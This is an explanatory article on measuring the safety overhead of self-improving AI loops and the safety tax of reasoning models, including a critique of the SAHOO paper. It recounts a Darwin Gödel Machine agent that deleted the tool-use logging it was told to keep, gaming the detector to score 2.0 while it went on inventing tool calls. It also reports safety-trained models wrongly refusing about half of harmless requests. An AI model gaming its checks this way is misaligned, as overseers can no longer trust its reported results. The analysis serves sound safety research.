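# Measuring the cost of safety in self-improving AI systems against an unconstrained baseline

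## What is compared, and in which units

A self-improving AI system repeatedly changes its own code, memory or weights and keeps some of the changes for the next round. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, call it self-improvement when a system helps produce a better version of itself or of its own outputs. They add that some evaluator, such as a test suite, proof checker, judge model or human rater, has to define "better". Many of these systems leave the underlying language model unchanged and rewrite the harness, meaning the prompts, tools, memory and control code around the model.

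A self-improvement loop that selects for a score tends to keep any change that raises the score, including unwanted ones. Developers therefore put safety constraints on the loop, which may slow its progress, lower the highest score it can reach, or increase the compute it needs. Ordinary model training has a similar tradeoff, the safety tax, which is the general capability a model loses when its developers make it safer. The usual way to measure a constraint's effect is to run the same loop with and without it, from the same starting point and on the same tasks. The comparison means little without first defining what the loop consists of, what the two runs share, and how to convert points of score into compute.

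### One round of the loop

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) builds a loop around a coding agent, with four steps in each round. The agent is a frozen language model with two tools, one for running shell commands and one for viewing and overwriting files. It tries to solve tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of changes to Python code repositories.

In the propose step, the surrounding program picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring high scorers with few descendants. The parent analyses the logs of its own benchmark attempts, suggests a feature it lacks, and adds it to its own codebase. One such feature was an edit tool that replaces a chosen string, whereas the original tool could only overwrite the whole file.

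The new agent first attempts 10 tasks to test whether it can still edit code. If it can, it attempts 50 more, and the strongest agents go on to 200.

Any child that compiles and can still edit a codebase enters the archive, even if it scores below its parent. Its score then affects how often the program picks it as a parent. After 80 rounds, the best score had risen from 20.0% to 50.0%. One run took about two weeks.

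Most loops of this kind are stricter at the last step. Each proposed change must pass a test, called an acceptance gate, before the system keeps it. *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes one such loop. An editor model produces two children from a parent program, a validation gate tests both children and the current program, and a ranking rule picks one of those that passed. If none passes, the simplest keep rule leaves the current program running, so the loop can carry forward a failure that the gate has detected.

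### Where a constraint can act

*Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) describes the general form of a round of self-improvement. An updater generates candidate changes from the current state and recent experience, a selection rule picks one, and the system commits it. A constraint can apply at several points in this process.

If the loop retrains weights, the constraint can be part of the training objective. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) gives the standard formulation, which maximises expected task return subject to a cap on expected cumulative risk. The cap holds only on average, so a single run can still exceed it. The same survey notes that in Safety Gym, a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, unconstrained learning reached high returns while violating the safety constraints.

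The second place is the acceptance gate. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) separates the estimate of a change's usefulness from the evidence that the change is authorized, because a useful change may still be unauthorized. *Masked Erosion* (So, Liu and Long, 2026) compares ten gate rules in practice. The simplest gate keeps a child that solves more tasks than its parent. A stricter one also runs the child 120 times on tasks that contain a trap, such as another user's password, and rejects it if it causes new harm or if its harm rate exceeds 5%.

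Developers can also restrict which parts the system may edit. One of the gates in *Masked Erosion* resets all safety text to the parent's wording after each edit. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the agent cannot edit the code that picks parents and maintains the archive. *Hyperagents* (2026) describes a successor that may also modify its own improvement mechanisms, so where to set this boundary is a design choice.

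The last type of guard restricts actions as they run, through sandboxes, time limits or a blocked network. It changes what the system can do during a round, and therefore what it can learn. *RSIGym* (2026) reports a run in which an agent had to improve a model by building training data for it, without access to the public network. The agent made synthetic tasks, collected about 2,600 trajectories and trained nine checkpoints. The run passed its audits, but the result did not beat the initial system. The agent traced the failure to its own data format, which had merged the model's reasoning into its messages, so that the checkpoints learned not to reason. An agent with full network access could have made the same mistake, so this result does not show that the network ban caused the failure.

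### Two arms and a valid score

The remedy is to run the loop twice from the same start, once with the constraint switched off (the unconstrained arm, or baseline) and once with it switched on (the constrained arm). Gong and colleagues propose this design for measuring the effect of letting a system update itself at all. Their two regimes start from matched configurations and differ in one declared intervention. The experimenter uses the same external evaluation for both and documents the tasks, the randomness and the budgets. This design also applies directly to a safety constraint. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) calls for much the same design when comparing two improvers, because a stronger final agent does not by itself show which part of the pipeline made the difference.

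The "unconstrained" baseline normally keeps every safeguard except the one under study. It would be unwise, for example, to run a coding loop outside a sandbox, even as a baseline. Comparing the baseline with the constrained system therefore measures the cost of adding one constraint to those already in place. The cost of two constraints together may differ from the sum of their separate costs, since both may reject the same changes.

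Both arms need a score that does not reward breaking the rules. A violation is an action or output that breaks the stated safety rule, whether or not the system completed the task. The valid score V counts only work completed without one. Over N tasks, with s_i the ordinary score on task i and x_i equal to 1 if the system committed a violation there and 0 otherwise,

V = (1/N) × Σ s_i (1 − x_i).

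The authorization study by Zhang and colleagues has a good model for this. It counts a program as fully correct only if the program completes its permitted work and causes no unauthorized effect, so an agent that refuses everything gets no credit. Partial, accidental or undetected violations are harder to score, and how they are scored can change the baseline's result a good deal.

V_u(C) is the valid score of the unconstrained arm after it has spent a total budget C, and V_c(C) is the same for the constrained arm. The total must include failed proposals and every safety check. *A Relative-Computability Theory* similarly counts acquisition, search and validation in the improvement budget, which it separates from the budget the finished agent spends on a task. The choice between tokens, dollars and processor hours can be made later, as long as both arms use the same unit.

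### The outcome gap and the compute ratio

There are two ways to compare the arms. The outcome gap fixes the budget and subtracts the scores:

D(C) = V_u(C) − V_c(C).

The compute ratio fixes the score and divides the budgets. If C_u(v) and C_c(v) are the smallest budgets at which the two arms reach the score v, then

R(v) = C_c(v) / C_u(v).

In an invented example, the unconstrained arm reaches 60 points at 100 units of compute, while the constrained arm reaches 54 points at 100 units and 60 points at 140. The gap D(100) is 6 points and the ratio R(60) is 1.4. Neither number can be calculated from the other. If the constrained curve were flatter beyond 100 units, the last 6 points might take another 300 units, and the ratio would be 4 with the same gap.

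People who benchmark optimization algorithms have argued about these two measures for years, under the names fixed budget and fixed target. Hansen, Auger and colleagues (2016), in *COCO*, strongly prefer the fixed target. They argue that a ratio of budgets supports a statement like "seven times faster", whereas nobody knows in advance how much harder it is to reach a value twice as good. *Benchmarking in Optimization* (2020) is more balanced, agreeing that the fixed target is easier to interpret but noting that the fixed budget always yields a well-defined result, while some runs may never reach a target. For a safety constraint, it makes sense to report both measures, and the whole curves if the loop recorded scores along the way.

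Noise limits the precision of both measures. The Darwin Gödel Machine tested most of its agents on 60 tasks or fewer. At a success rate near 50%, a score on 60 tasks has a standard error of about 6.5 percentage points, which is larger than the gap in the invented example. Giving both arms the same tasks reduces the noise somewhat, and repeating the runs reduces it more, but each run takes two weeks, so few groups will do many.

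### When the constrained arm never reaches the score

Suppose the constrained arm in the example had stopped at 200 units with 58 points. Then there is only a lower bound on C_c(60), and the correct entry is "R(60) greater than 2", along with the budget and score at which the run stopped. A ratio at a lower score that both arms reached is also worth adding. Leaving the case out, or writing 2.0 as if the arm had reached 60 points at 200 units, makes the constraint's overhead look smaller than the evidence supports.

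Hansen and colleagues list three remedies. The first is to run the algorithm longer. The second is to fall back on the final score, which they would then trust only for a ranking. The third, which requires several runs with at least one success, is to simulate restarts by drawing runs at random until a successful one comes up and adding up the compute used by every run drawn. The average of these totals is close to what *Towards Dynamic Algorithm Selection for Numerical Black-Box Optimization* (2020) calls expected running time, which is in effect the compute of all runs divided by the number that reached the target.

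In an extension of the invented example, the experimenter runs the constrained arm five times with a cap of 200 units. Four runs reach 60 points at 140 units, and one reaches the cap without getting there. The expected number of units per success is (4 × 140 + 200) / 4 = 190. If all five baseline runs needed 100 units, the ratio is 1.9. Averaging only the successful runs would give 1.4 again, because it leaves out the failed run.

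The restart calculation assumes that an operator would discard a stalled run and start again, and its result depends on when the stalled run stopped. If no run succeeds, only the lower bound remains. The bound is not enough to determine whether the constraint delays reaching the score or prevents it permanently. A curve that is still rising at the cap is weak evidence of a delay.

If much of the baseline's work involves violations, its valid score may also never reach v, and the gap may even be negative.

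### Why a loop differs from a single training run

If safety checks make a single training run 10% more expensive, a developer with a fixed budget trains about 9% less, and the loss happens only once. In a self-improvement loop, each round starts from what the previous round produced, so a delay in one round also delays every later round.

Take another invented case. Each round multiplies capability by 1.01, and checks make each round of the constrained arm 10% dearer but change nothing else. By the time the unconstrained arm has done n rounds, the constrained arm has paid for n/1.1 of them. It is n/11 rounds behind, and its capability is 1.01^(−n/11) times that of the baseline. With both arms starting at 1:

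| Rounds done by the unconstrained arm | Rounds done by the constrained arm | Unconstrained capability | Constrained capability | Constrained arm behind by | Compute ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 91 | 2.70 | 2.47 | 9% | 1.1 |
| 200 | 182 | 7.32 | 6.11 | 17% | 1.1 |
| 300 | 273 | 19.8 | 15.1 | 24% | 1.1 |

The constraint and the ratio are the same in every row, but the gap grows. Two studies of the same constraint could therefore correctly report losses of 9% and 24% if one ran its loop three times as long as the other. For a loop, a reported gap is close to useless without the budget at which it was measured.

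All of this assumes that every round adds the same percentage for the same compute, however far the system has come. Real loops do not grow this steadily. The Darwin Gödel Machine's rise from 20% to 50% in 80 rounds averages about 1.15% a round, which is close to the invented figure, but at that rate it would have reached the benchmark's maximum of 100% some 60 rounds later. Growth on a bounded test has to slow down. When Zhang and colleagues froze the part of that system that modifies the agents, the gains tapered off quickly. If both arms level off towards the same ceiling, the gap between their scores shrinks again, possibly to nothing, while the constrained arm may still need 10% more compute to reach any score below the ceiling.

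The cost per round also changes. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that loops that train a model on its own output discard most exploratory attempts, and that the cost of each example kept grows rapidly as tasks approach the limit of the model's ability. A safety check with a fixed cost would then make up a shrinking share of the total, unlike one that runs on every attempt.

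### Where the overhead comes from

Safety overhead is a general term for how much the constraint lowers the score at equal compute, or how much more compute is needed for an equal score. It can come from resources used for checks, from good changes that the constraint blocks, and from missed gains that were possible only by violating it.

Checks are the easiest to count. In *Masked Erosion*, a gate decision requires running the parent and child on 40 tasks each, for a total of 80 runs. Auditing the child for harm adds 120 runs, which brings the total to 200, or two and a half times as many.

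Some safety checks run inside the finished agent, and how much they reduce its performance depends on the budget per task. So and colleagues gave an agent in a simulated operations service four written safeguards, including asking the owner before deleting anything and doing a dry run before a bulk deletion. With three steps per task, the agent running on the DeepSeek model solved 30% of harmless tasks with the safeguards and 100% without them. With four steps, the safeguards did not reduce its success rate in the calibration runs, so testing only three steps would give a misleading picture of their effect.

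Rejected good changes do not show up in the accounts in this way. The strictest statistical gate in the same study keeps a change only if a significance test at the 5% level confirms that it raised task success. It accepted an edit with a real gain of 7.5 percentage points in 8% of decisions, against 96% for the gate that keeps whatever scored higher. Loosening the test to the 20% level raised acceptance to 54%, but the gate then also accepted 17% of the edits that deleted a safeguard while another one still backed it up. The test checks task success rather than safety. It protected the safeguards because it required strong evidence of a gain, and it rejected good edits for the same reason.

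The curves alone cannot separate the compute used by the checks from the progress lost when the gate rejects good changes. In the compounding example, suppose the checks use no compute, but the gate rejects enough good changes to lower growth from 1.01 to 1.009 per round. The compute ratio is then constant at about 1.11, nearly the same as with the 10% compute overhead. Comparing the arms after an equal number of rounds, regardless of compute, distinguishes the two cases. The overhead leaves no gap, while the rejections leave one of about 9% after 100 rounds. Gong and colleagues recommend keeping the rejected candidates and re-evaluating them under comparable conditions to see whether selection favours risky changes. The same records would also show how many good changes the gate rejected.

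A different kind of gain is possible only through a violation, as happened with the Darwin Gödel Machine. Its underlying model sometimes wrote out tool calls and invented their results without calling any tool. The developers used the self-improvement loop to try to fix this, scoring agents from 0 to 2. To detect invented calls, they had the agent's code log special markers whenever it really used a tool, and they instructed the agent not to change those markers. After two modifications in its lineage, one agent reached the perfect score of 2.0 by removing the logging, which left the detector with nothing to find, while the invented calls continued. The best agent that did not cheat scored 1.67.

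A constraint that protected the logging would take away no usable ability, because the agent that scored 2.0 had not solved the problem. On the raw score, however, the constraint would appear to lower performance by 0.33 points. Other violations, such as logging in with another user's password, may let an agent complete the task, but the operator has prohibited them, so the system could not legitimately have delivered the result. In both cases, the valid score removes the gain from the unconstrained arm before the difference between the arms is calculated.

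This works only as well as the rule that defines a violation. A ban on all network access prevents a system from stealing test answers, but also from downloading a public manual. If the experimenter counts every connection as a violation, the valid score also excludes any gain from using the manual, so the measured overhead omits a real loss of legitimate capability. The scoring rule should specify the harm itself, even where the constraint has to be broader.

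## Safety training of reasoning models, measured before and after

The idea of a safety tax comes from ordinary model training, which has no self-improvement loop. Measuring the tax requires only one model, which researchers score before and after safety training. In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) trace the idea to a 2021 paper by Askell and colleagues, who called it the alignment tax and suggested that safety training may make a model weaker.

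The term then spread to models trained on human feedback, where people's preferences between answers steer the training. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model of this kind, mixed updates on pretraining-style text into the feedback stage. According to Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, such mixing can reduce the loss of capability but increases compute. The usual formula covers only the loss of capability:

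T = S_before − S_after,

where S is the score on general tests such as maths or science questions. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, use a variant that sets T to zero whenever the score went up. This has a drawback. If safety training had no effect at all, noise would still make about half of the measured taxes positive, and replacing the negative ones with zero would leave a positive average. The plain difference doesn't have this problem.

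### One reasoning model, two safety datasets

A reasoning model writes out a long chain of thought before its answer. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) started from s1.1-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model which its developers made by fine-tuning a Qwen model on worked examples of reasoning. That fine-tuning raised the model's average score on three reasoning tests from 40.76% to 63.40%, but also raised its harmful score from 16.7% to 60.4%. The harmful score is the share of 1,000 harmful prompts to which the model gives an answer that a moderation model judges harmful.

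They then fine-tuned the model separately on two datasets, each time using 1,000 safety examples for five epochs (passes through the data). In DirectRefusal, every example has the same short thought, "I should not answer this question!", followed by a refusal. SafeChain's examples have long chains of thought about why a request is harmful.

| Model | AIME24 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Harmful score |
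| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen model before reasoning training | 16.67 | 40.40 | 65.20 | 40.76 | 16.7 |
| s1.1-32B, before safety training | 40.00 | 58.59 | 91.60 | 63.40 | 60.4 |
| After DirectRefusal | 13.33 | 35.35 | 48.80 | 32.49 | 0.8 |
| After SafeChain | 30.00 | 51.52 | 87.40 | 56.31 | 30.8 |

AIME24 and MATH500 are maths tests, and GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions. Average accuracy across the three falls by 30.91 points with DirectRefusal and 7.09 with SafeChain. The DirectRefusal drop is far too large to be noise. The SafeChain drop is less certain, because AIME24 has only 30 problems and the 10-point drop on it amounts to three of them.

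DirectRefusal also left the model worse at math than it had been before it learned to reason, scoring 48.8% on MATH500 against 65.2%. The training used less compute than SafeChain, about 10 minutes on eight H200 processors against about 15, so the amount of extra training can't explain the difference between the two datasets' effects, and their content or format must matter.

Huang and colleagues repeated the test on two other reasoning models built from the same Qwen model, measuring capability only on GPQA. DirectRefusal lowered both models' GPQA scores by about 15 points. SafeChain lowered DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's score by only 1.01 points, but the model's harmful score fell only from 50.7% to 42.1%. SafeChain lowered LIMO32B's GPQA score by 8.08 points without making the model safer, as its harmful score went from 29.5% to 30.5%.

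### The missing control

The LIMO32B result is hard to attribute to safety itself, because the "after" model both learned from safety examples and went through an additional training stage on text that it would not have written itself. Fine-tuning on unfamiliar text can make a model forget things, whatever the text is about. Similarly, the reasoning training of s1.1-32B made the model less safe, more than tripling its harmful score, even though the training used no harmful data by design.

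A before-and-after design cannot separate these two effects. Separating them would require a third model, trained from the same starting model with the same settings and number of steps, but on neutral data of similar style. For SafeChain, the neutral data could be harmless questions with chains of thought of similar length, written by the same outside model. The questions should not be maths or science problems, because practice on those could raise the test scores. For DirectRefusal, each neutral example would need an equally short, fixed thought followed by a brief ordinary answer. Otherwise the comparison would mix up learning to refuse with learning to stop thinking.

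With this control, the tax splits into two parts:

T = (S_before − S_neutral) + (S_neutral − S_safety).

The 7.1-point drop in s1.1-32B's average after SafeChain training combines the loss from extra training of this style with any further loss from the safety content. As an invented example, if training on a neutral counterpart to SafeChain left the model with an average of 58.4%, the extra training would account for 5.0 points and the safety content for 2.1. Huang and colleagues did not run this comparison, so the actual split is unknown. They also used only supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers, and they caution that the result might not hold for reinforcement learning.

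### Rewriting the safety data in the model's own words

Huang and colleagues noticed that SafeChain's examples originally came from a larger DeepSeek model, and they suspected that this was why the DeepSeek model lost so little. Xie and colleagues based a method on this idea. Before safety training, they have the model restate each chain of thought and each answer in its own words, and then they train it on the restated dataset. They keep the original text wherever a restatement runs past 5,000 tokens or comments on the instructions instead of following them.

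Rewriting the data keeps the safety content but removes the foreign style, which is nearly the reverse of the neutral-data control. On s1.1-7B, a smaller relative of the model above, ordinary training on DirectRefusal lowered the average score on four reasoning tests from 57.8% to 18.5%. With rewritten data, it fell only to 48.7%. So about 30 of the 39 points lost depended on how the examples were written. The remaining 9.1 points could come from safety, the extra training, or both.

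Rewriting helped less with STAR-1, another set of safety examples with written-out reasoning, where it reduced the tax from 17.1 to 13.7 points. It also lowered the share of safe responses after DirectRefusal training, from 98.8% to 91.2% on WildJailbreak, a set of prompts designed to get around a model's refusals.

A second experiment varied the number of unrewritten examples. Ten DirectRefusal examples raised the average safety score from 38.3% to 89.3%, compared with 99.5% for 1,000 examples. The model wrongly refused about half of a set of harmless requests with either ten or 1,000 examples. It had therefore mostly learned to refuse, rightly or wrongly, after ten examples. Yet reasoning accuracy fell from 56.6% with 100 examples to 16.4% with 600. If learning to refuse were the only cause of the lost accuracy, most of the loss should have occurred before the model had seen 100 examples.

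This isn't conclusive. Xie and colleagues found that the retrained models keep repeating stock phrases from the safety data, which they say is why the models' maths answers share so few words with the original model's. Some of the drop in maths scores may therefore come from the models wrongly refusing problems, a habit that could have spread to maths later than to other harmless requests. The scores also seem to vary a good deal between runs. With 600 unrewritten examples, the score was 16.4% in one experiment and 29.0% in a companion experiment that appears to use the same setting. Rewriting all 600 examples raised the score from 29.0% to 66.4%, a much larger difference than the one between runs.

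The two versions used the same number of epochs and training settings, but their total compute was not matched. The model first generates a new chain of thought and a new answer for every example, and a restated thought may be longer than DirectRefusal's six words, which would make each epoch use more compute.

### Removing the part of the update that does damage

Two other methods change the training updates. A training step moves the model's weights against the gradient, the direction in which the training loss rises fastest. If a step that lowers the safety loss also raises the loss on maths problems, the developer can subtract the part of the step that raises the maths loss.

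The method in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* is called orthogonal gradient projection. Every few steps, it computes gradients on small samples of general data, one for helpfulness and one for truthfulness. From these it builds perpendicular directions u_j of length 1. It then removes from the safety gradient g everything that lies along them:

g' = g − Σ ⟨g, u_j⟩ u_j,

where ⟨g, u_j⟩ measures how much of g points along u_j. For a small enough step, the corrected update leaves the losses on the general samples unchanged. Sun and colleagues stress that this is a local approximation and no guarantee for other abilities.

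The tests of the projection used ordinary instruction-following models, not reasoning models. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with supervised fine-tuning, the average over six general benchmarks fell by 1.24 points with the projection, compared with 3.26 for plain safety training. Nearly all of the remaining loss was on AdvGLUE, a test of robustness to altered inputs, where the model lost 7.8 points with the projection and 8.1 without it. The samples had covered helpfulness and truthfulness, so it's not surprising that robustness got little protection.

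The headline figure in that study, an average gain of 39.06% against 33.91% for plain training, is less informative because it averages percentage changes across ten safety and capability benchmarks. On one of these, SimpleQA, the original model answered only 3.33% of factual questions correctly. Plain training lowered this to 0.79%, and the projected version raised it to 3.61%. These are changes of −76% and +8%, and the difference between them adds about 8.5 points to the projected version's lead in the ten-benchmark average, more than the entire lead of 5.15 points. Changes in score points are therefore a more reliable measure of the safety tax than percentage changes.

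Sun and colleagues also did not match compute, and they leave stronger compute-matched baselines to future work. The projection raised training time by 61%, from 1 hour 49 minutes to 2 hours 56 minutes, but raised the number of input tokens by only 11%, so a compute ratio would differ greatly depending on which measure it used.

*SAVeR²* applies a similar correction to reasoning models during reinforcement learning. After a warm-up on 100 safety examples, the model earns rewards for recognising the risk in a request, avoiding harmful content, keeping its answer consistent with its reasoning, and offering safe help. The paper calls these rewards verifiable, although another language model, GPT-4o, assigns them using written guidelines. The same training run includes maths problems with checkable answers and code that the system can execute.

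The correction applies only when the safety gradient g_s and the reasoning gradient g_r conflict, that is, when ⟨g_s, g_r⟩ is negative:

g_s' = g_s − (⟨g_s, g_r⟩ / ‖g_r‖²) g_r.

If g_r = (1, 0) and g_s = (−0.5, 1), the −0.5 would push the weights in a direction that worsens reasoning, so the method removes it and leaves (0, 1). If g_s were (0.5, 1), the method would leave it unchanged because the 0.5 helps reasoning. Orthogonal projection would remove the first component in both cases.

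The 7-billion-parameter model's average on five maths, coding and knowledge tests went from 65.50% to 64.82%, a tax of 0.68 points. The average hides a drop from 39.76% to 33.73% on LiveCodeBench, a set of 166 programming problems. Small gains on three of the other tests made up for less than half of it. The 1.5-billion and 14-billion models scored slightly higher after training than before. Because the tests and models differ, the rows below can't be ranked against each other:

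| Method and model | Tax with plain safety training | Remaining tax | Was compute matched? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rewritten DirectRefusal data, s1.1-7B | 39.3 | 9.1 | Same epochs, with rewriting as an extra cost |
| Rewritten DirectRefusal data, s1.1-32B | 21.4 | 8.3 | Same epochs, with rewriting as an extra cost |
| Orthogonal projection, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 3.26 | 1.24 | No, 61% more training time |
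| SAVeR², DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 3.75, using one overall safety reward | 0.68 | No, with extra gradient calculations that the paper calls marginal |

The small tax in the last row may understate how much safety training reduced reasoning ability. The run also trained on maths and code, which may have improved reasoning by about as much as safety training reduced it. The before-and-after formula would then give a tax near zero. A run on the maths and code alone, with the same number of updates, would show whether this happened, but Sun and colleagues compare the finished model only with its starting point and with other safety methods.

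### Why a loop needs a parallel run

This problem is worse in a self-improvement loop, because the loop is meant to improve performance. Suppose the Darwin Gödel Machine, which rose from 20% to 50%, had reached only 45% with an added safety constraint and the same total budget. The before-and-after formula would give a tax of 20 − 45 = −25 points, and the variant that cuts off negative values would give zero. Both would miss the 5 points lost to the constraint. Any loop that improves at all would seem to lose nothing to its safety constraint, and running it for longer would make the constraint look even better.

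The outcome gap uses the unconstrained arm as its reference, not the starting score, because the system's score would have changed even without the constraint. The unconstrained arm also serves the same purpose as the neutral-data control. Both arms go through self-modification, so any forgetting caused by repeated updates in general affects both, and the difference between them reflects only what the constraint adds or prevents.

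The theory in *SAVeR²* makes this comparison for a single training step. It defines the tax as the reasoning performance after an update on reasoning data alone, minus the performance after the joint update, with both starting from the same weights. Adding up these single-step taxes does not give the performance lost over a whole run, because each new comparison starts from weights that safety training has already changed. An unconstrained loop would have reached different weights by then. For instance, if a constraint blocks a useful editing tool in round 3, the loss in that round may be a single point, but the unconstrained arm can use the tool to build better tools in rounds 4 to 80. Measuring those later gains requires a second run that keeps its own changes from round to round.

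## SAHOO, a safeguarded loop reported without an unconstrained run

In March 2026, *SAHOO* reported gains of 18.3% in code and 16.8% in mathematical reasoning from a self-improvement loop with several safeguards. The paper reports no unconstrained run, so it does not show how much the system would have improved without the safeguards.

The loop has Qwen3-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, revise each of its answers for up to 20 cycles. There are 189 tasks, 63 each from HumanEval (short Python programming problems), GSM8K (grade-school maths word problems) and TruthfulQA (questions that test whether a model repeats common misconceptions). The surrounding program scores each answer's quality, checks the answer against a list of constraints, and measures how far it has drifted from the first answer. It then adds the results to the prompt for the next attempt.

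Chen and colleagues' survey classifies revising outputs separately from training on self-generated data and from changing the harness. SAHOO revises outputs while the model's weights stay fixed, so an improvement on one task doesn't help with the next, and any compounding ends after at most 20 cycles. According to the appendix, the quality score comes from a comparison with a reference solution, so the feedback can carry information about the right answer, an advantage that a deployed system would lack. This makes the rise from the starting score harder to interpret, though two arms with the same feedback would still be comparable.

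### The Goal Drift Index

The main safeguard is the Goal Drift Index, a weighted sum of four distances from the model's original behaviour:

| Part | What it compares | How it measures the change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Semantic | Meaning of the first and current answers | (1 − cosine similarity) / 2, using embeddings, which represent meaning as lists of numbers |
| Lexical | Vocabulary | Jensen–Shannon divergence, a distance between two sets of word frequencies |
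| Structural | Length, line count, code blocks, lists | Average relative change, with each feature capped at 1 |
| Distributional | Original and recent answers as groups | Wasserstein distance, or how far one cloud of embeddings must move to match the other |

The weights are non-negative and add up to 1. A calibration step picks the weights that best rank answers that experts marked as drifted above those they did not, then sets a separate alarm threshold for each type of task. In an invented example with equal weights, a cosine similarity of 0.8 gives a semantic distance of 0.1. If the lexical, structural and distributional distances are 0.3, 0.6 and 0.2, the index is 0.30.

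The calibration used only 18 tasks with three cycles each. If the tasks were split evenly, each threshold depends on six tasks. None of the calibration answers came from the later cycles, where, according to the paper, drift should do more harm.

A more basic problem is that the index measures change, whether good or bad. Suppose the model gives a wrong one-line answer to a maths problem, then corrects it with four lines of working. The goal is the same and the answer is now right, but the line count has risen by 300%, so that feature reaches its cap of 1, and the vocabulary has changed too. Expert labels can shift weight away from the least useful signals, but a distance between texts still can't show whether a change is a correction or a deterioration. The paper warns that if the original model is misaligned, the index measures drift from that starting point.

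### Constraints and stopping rules

The constraint checks are closer to what "violation" means in the rest of this comparison. They cover properties such as valid code syntax and the absence of invented facts. The constraint score is the share of constraints that an answer satisfies. The program lists any broken constraints in the next prompt, with an instruction to repair them. If an answer satisfies none, the loop stops immediately.

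Another rule estimates the risk that the next answer will be clearly worse than the best one so far:

risk ≈ Φ((Q_max − δ − Q_next) / σ),

where Q_max is the best quality so far, Q_next is a forecast from the trend of past scores, σ is their standard deviation, and δ is the smallest fall that counts as a regression. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the result into a probability. With a best score of 0.80, a forecast of 0.78, a δ of 0.05 and a σ of 0.04, the risk is Φ(−0.75), or about 23%. Above a chosen threshold, the system issues a warning and considers pausing.

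This regression rule depends only on task quality. A developer with no interest in safety might add it to avoid wasting compute, so it may not belong only in the constrained arm. If the aim is to measure the cost of the drift and constraint checks, both arms should have it.

### What the results show

| Domain | Quality at the start | Quality at the end | Gain in points | Constraint violations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
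| Code | 0.672 | 0.795 | 12.3 | 0 |
| Mathematics | 0.689 | 0.805 | 11.6 | 0 |
| Truthfulness | 0.678 | 0.704 | 2.6 | 170 |

The headline percentages are relative to the starting scores, so the 18.3% for code is a gain of 12.3 points.

The truthfulness result is weak. Violations average 2.7 per question, although one answer may account for several. The paper scores quality and constraints separately, so the final 0.704 is not a valid score. With 63 questions, a typical answer contributes about 1.1 points to the average. If three more answers broke a constraint at the end than at the start, the gain in valid score would disappear.

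The zeros are hard to interpret for a different reason. Even without a safeguard, Qwen3-8B may write syntactically valid Python in nearly every attempt, in which case the check had nothing to prevent. The regression rate has the same problem. It was 0.7% after *SAHOO* excluded one outlier task, on which the model seems to have alternated between two strategies. The rate could be low because the safeguard worked well or because this kind of loop rarely regresses, but *SAHOO* treats it as validation of its risk estimate.

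### The comparison that the paper leaves implicit

The SAHOO paper calls its comparison with a loop without safeguards "implicit" and says that such a loop "would likely" drift much more and preserve fewer constraints. It also concludes that safeguards enable beneficial self-improvement rather than prevent it, which would be true only if the loop without safeguards gained less. The reported code score of 0.795 can't establish this on its own. The safeguards would have raised the score by 3.5 points if the loop without them reached 0.76, but lowered it by 5.5 points if that loop reached 0.85.

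The prediction about drift is plausible. *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation* (2025) followed code through ten rounds of AI revision and found that later rounds introduced vulnerabilities at higher rates than early ones. When the prompts asked for better security, 27% of the revisions brought a net improvement, mostly in the first three rounds. *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS* (2026) tracked how often revised code ended up with more vulnerabilities than the original, and found a rate of 28.6% even with explicit instructions to harden the code.

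These studies show that an experimenter can measure deterioration in a loop without strong safeguards. Their results can't replace the unconstrained run missing from *SAHOO*, because they measure vulnerabilities in code, while *SAHOO* uses a drift index on short programming, maths and factual questions. They also give some reason to doubt *SAHOO*'s repair step, which likewise relies on telling the model what to fix.

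The paper also claims that its framework is in the Pareto-optimal region, where no alternative offers more quality without more drift. According to its appendix, different stopping rules and constraint strengths produce different points on this frontier, so finding the frontier requires varying them. Following one configuration through its cycles doesn't show whether another would have produced higher quality with less drift.

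### The Capability Alignment Ratio

To summarise the tradeoff, the paper divides the gain in quality by the drift:

CAR = (Q_c − Q_0) / GDI_c,

where Q_0 is the starting quality, and Q_c and GDI_c are the quality and the index at cycle c. A high Capability Alignment Ratio means that the answers improved a lot for each unit of drift. This may help an operator decide whether to allow another cycle, but it isn't a safety overhead, because every term comes from the same run. If a safeguard halved both the gain and the drift, the ratio would stay the same even though half of the improvement had gone.

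The reported values are also difficult to reproduce. Dividing the mean gain by the mean drift gives about 0.38 for code and 0.07 for truthfulness, while the paper reports 0.671 and 0.599. This need not be an error, since the mean of several ratios can differ from the ratio of the means. For example, if one task gains 0.02 with a drift of 0.5 and another gains 0.10 with a drift of 0.1, their ratios are 0.04 and 1.0. These average 0.52, but the mean gain divided by the mean drift is 0.06/0.30, or 0.20.

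For truthfulness, the reported figure is more than eight times the ratio of the means. A few answers with very little drift could produce this difference, because dividing by a small drift gives a large ratio. Averaging over all cycles could also raise the figure, since the paper finds that early cycles are more efficient than later ones. The appendix defines the ratio for a single cycle and recommends smoothing when comparing successive cycles, but it gives no rule for averaging over tasks, so it doesn't explain the difference.

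Truthfulness is almost as efficient as code by the reported ratios, but less than a fifth as efficient by the ratio of the means. The second result fits better with the paper's remark that improving truthfulness sacrifices more alignment. Readers could calculate both measures if the paper published the gain and drift for each task.

### Why the baseline needs a random-stopping arm

The missing comparison is a run of the same loop with the safeguards off, using the same tasks, first answers, cap of 20 cycles and scoring. Both runs must also return answers in the same way. If one returned its best answer so far and the other its latest, the difference in their scores would partly reflect that choice.

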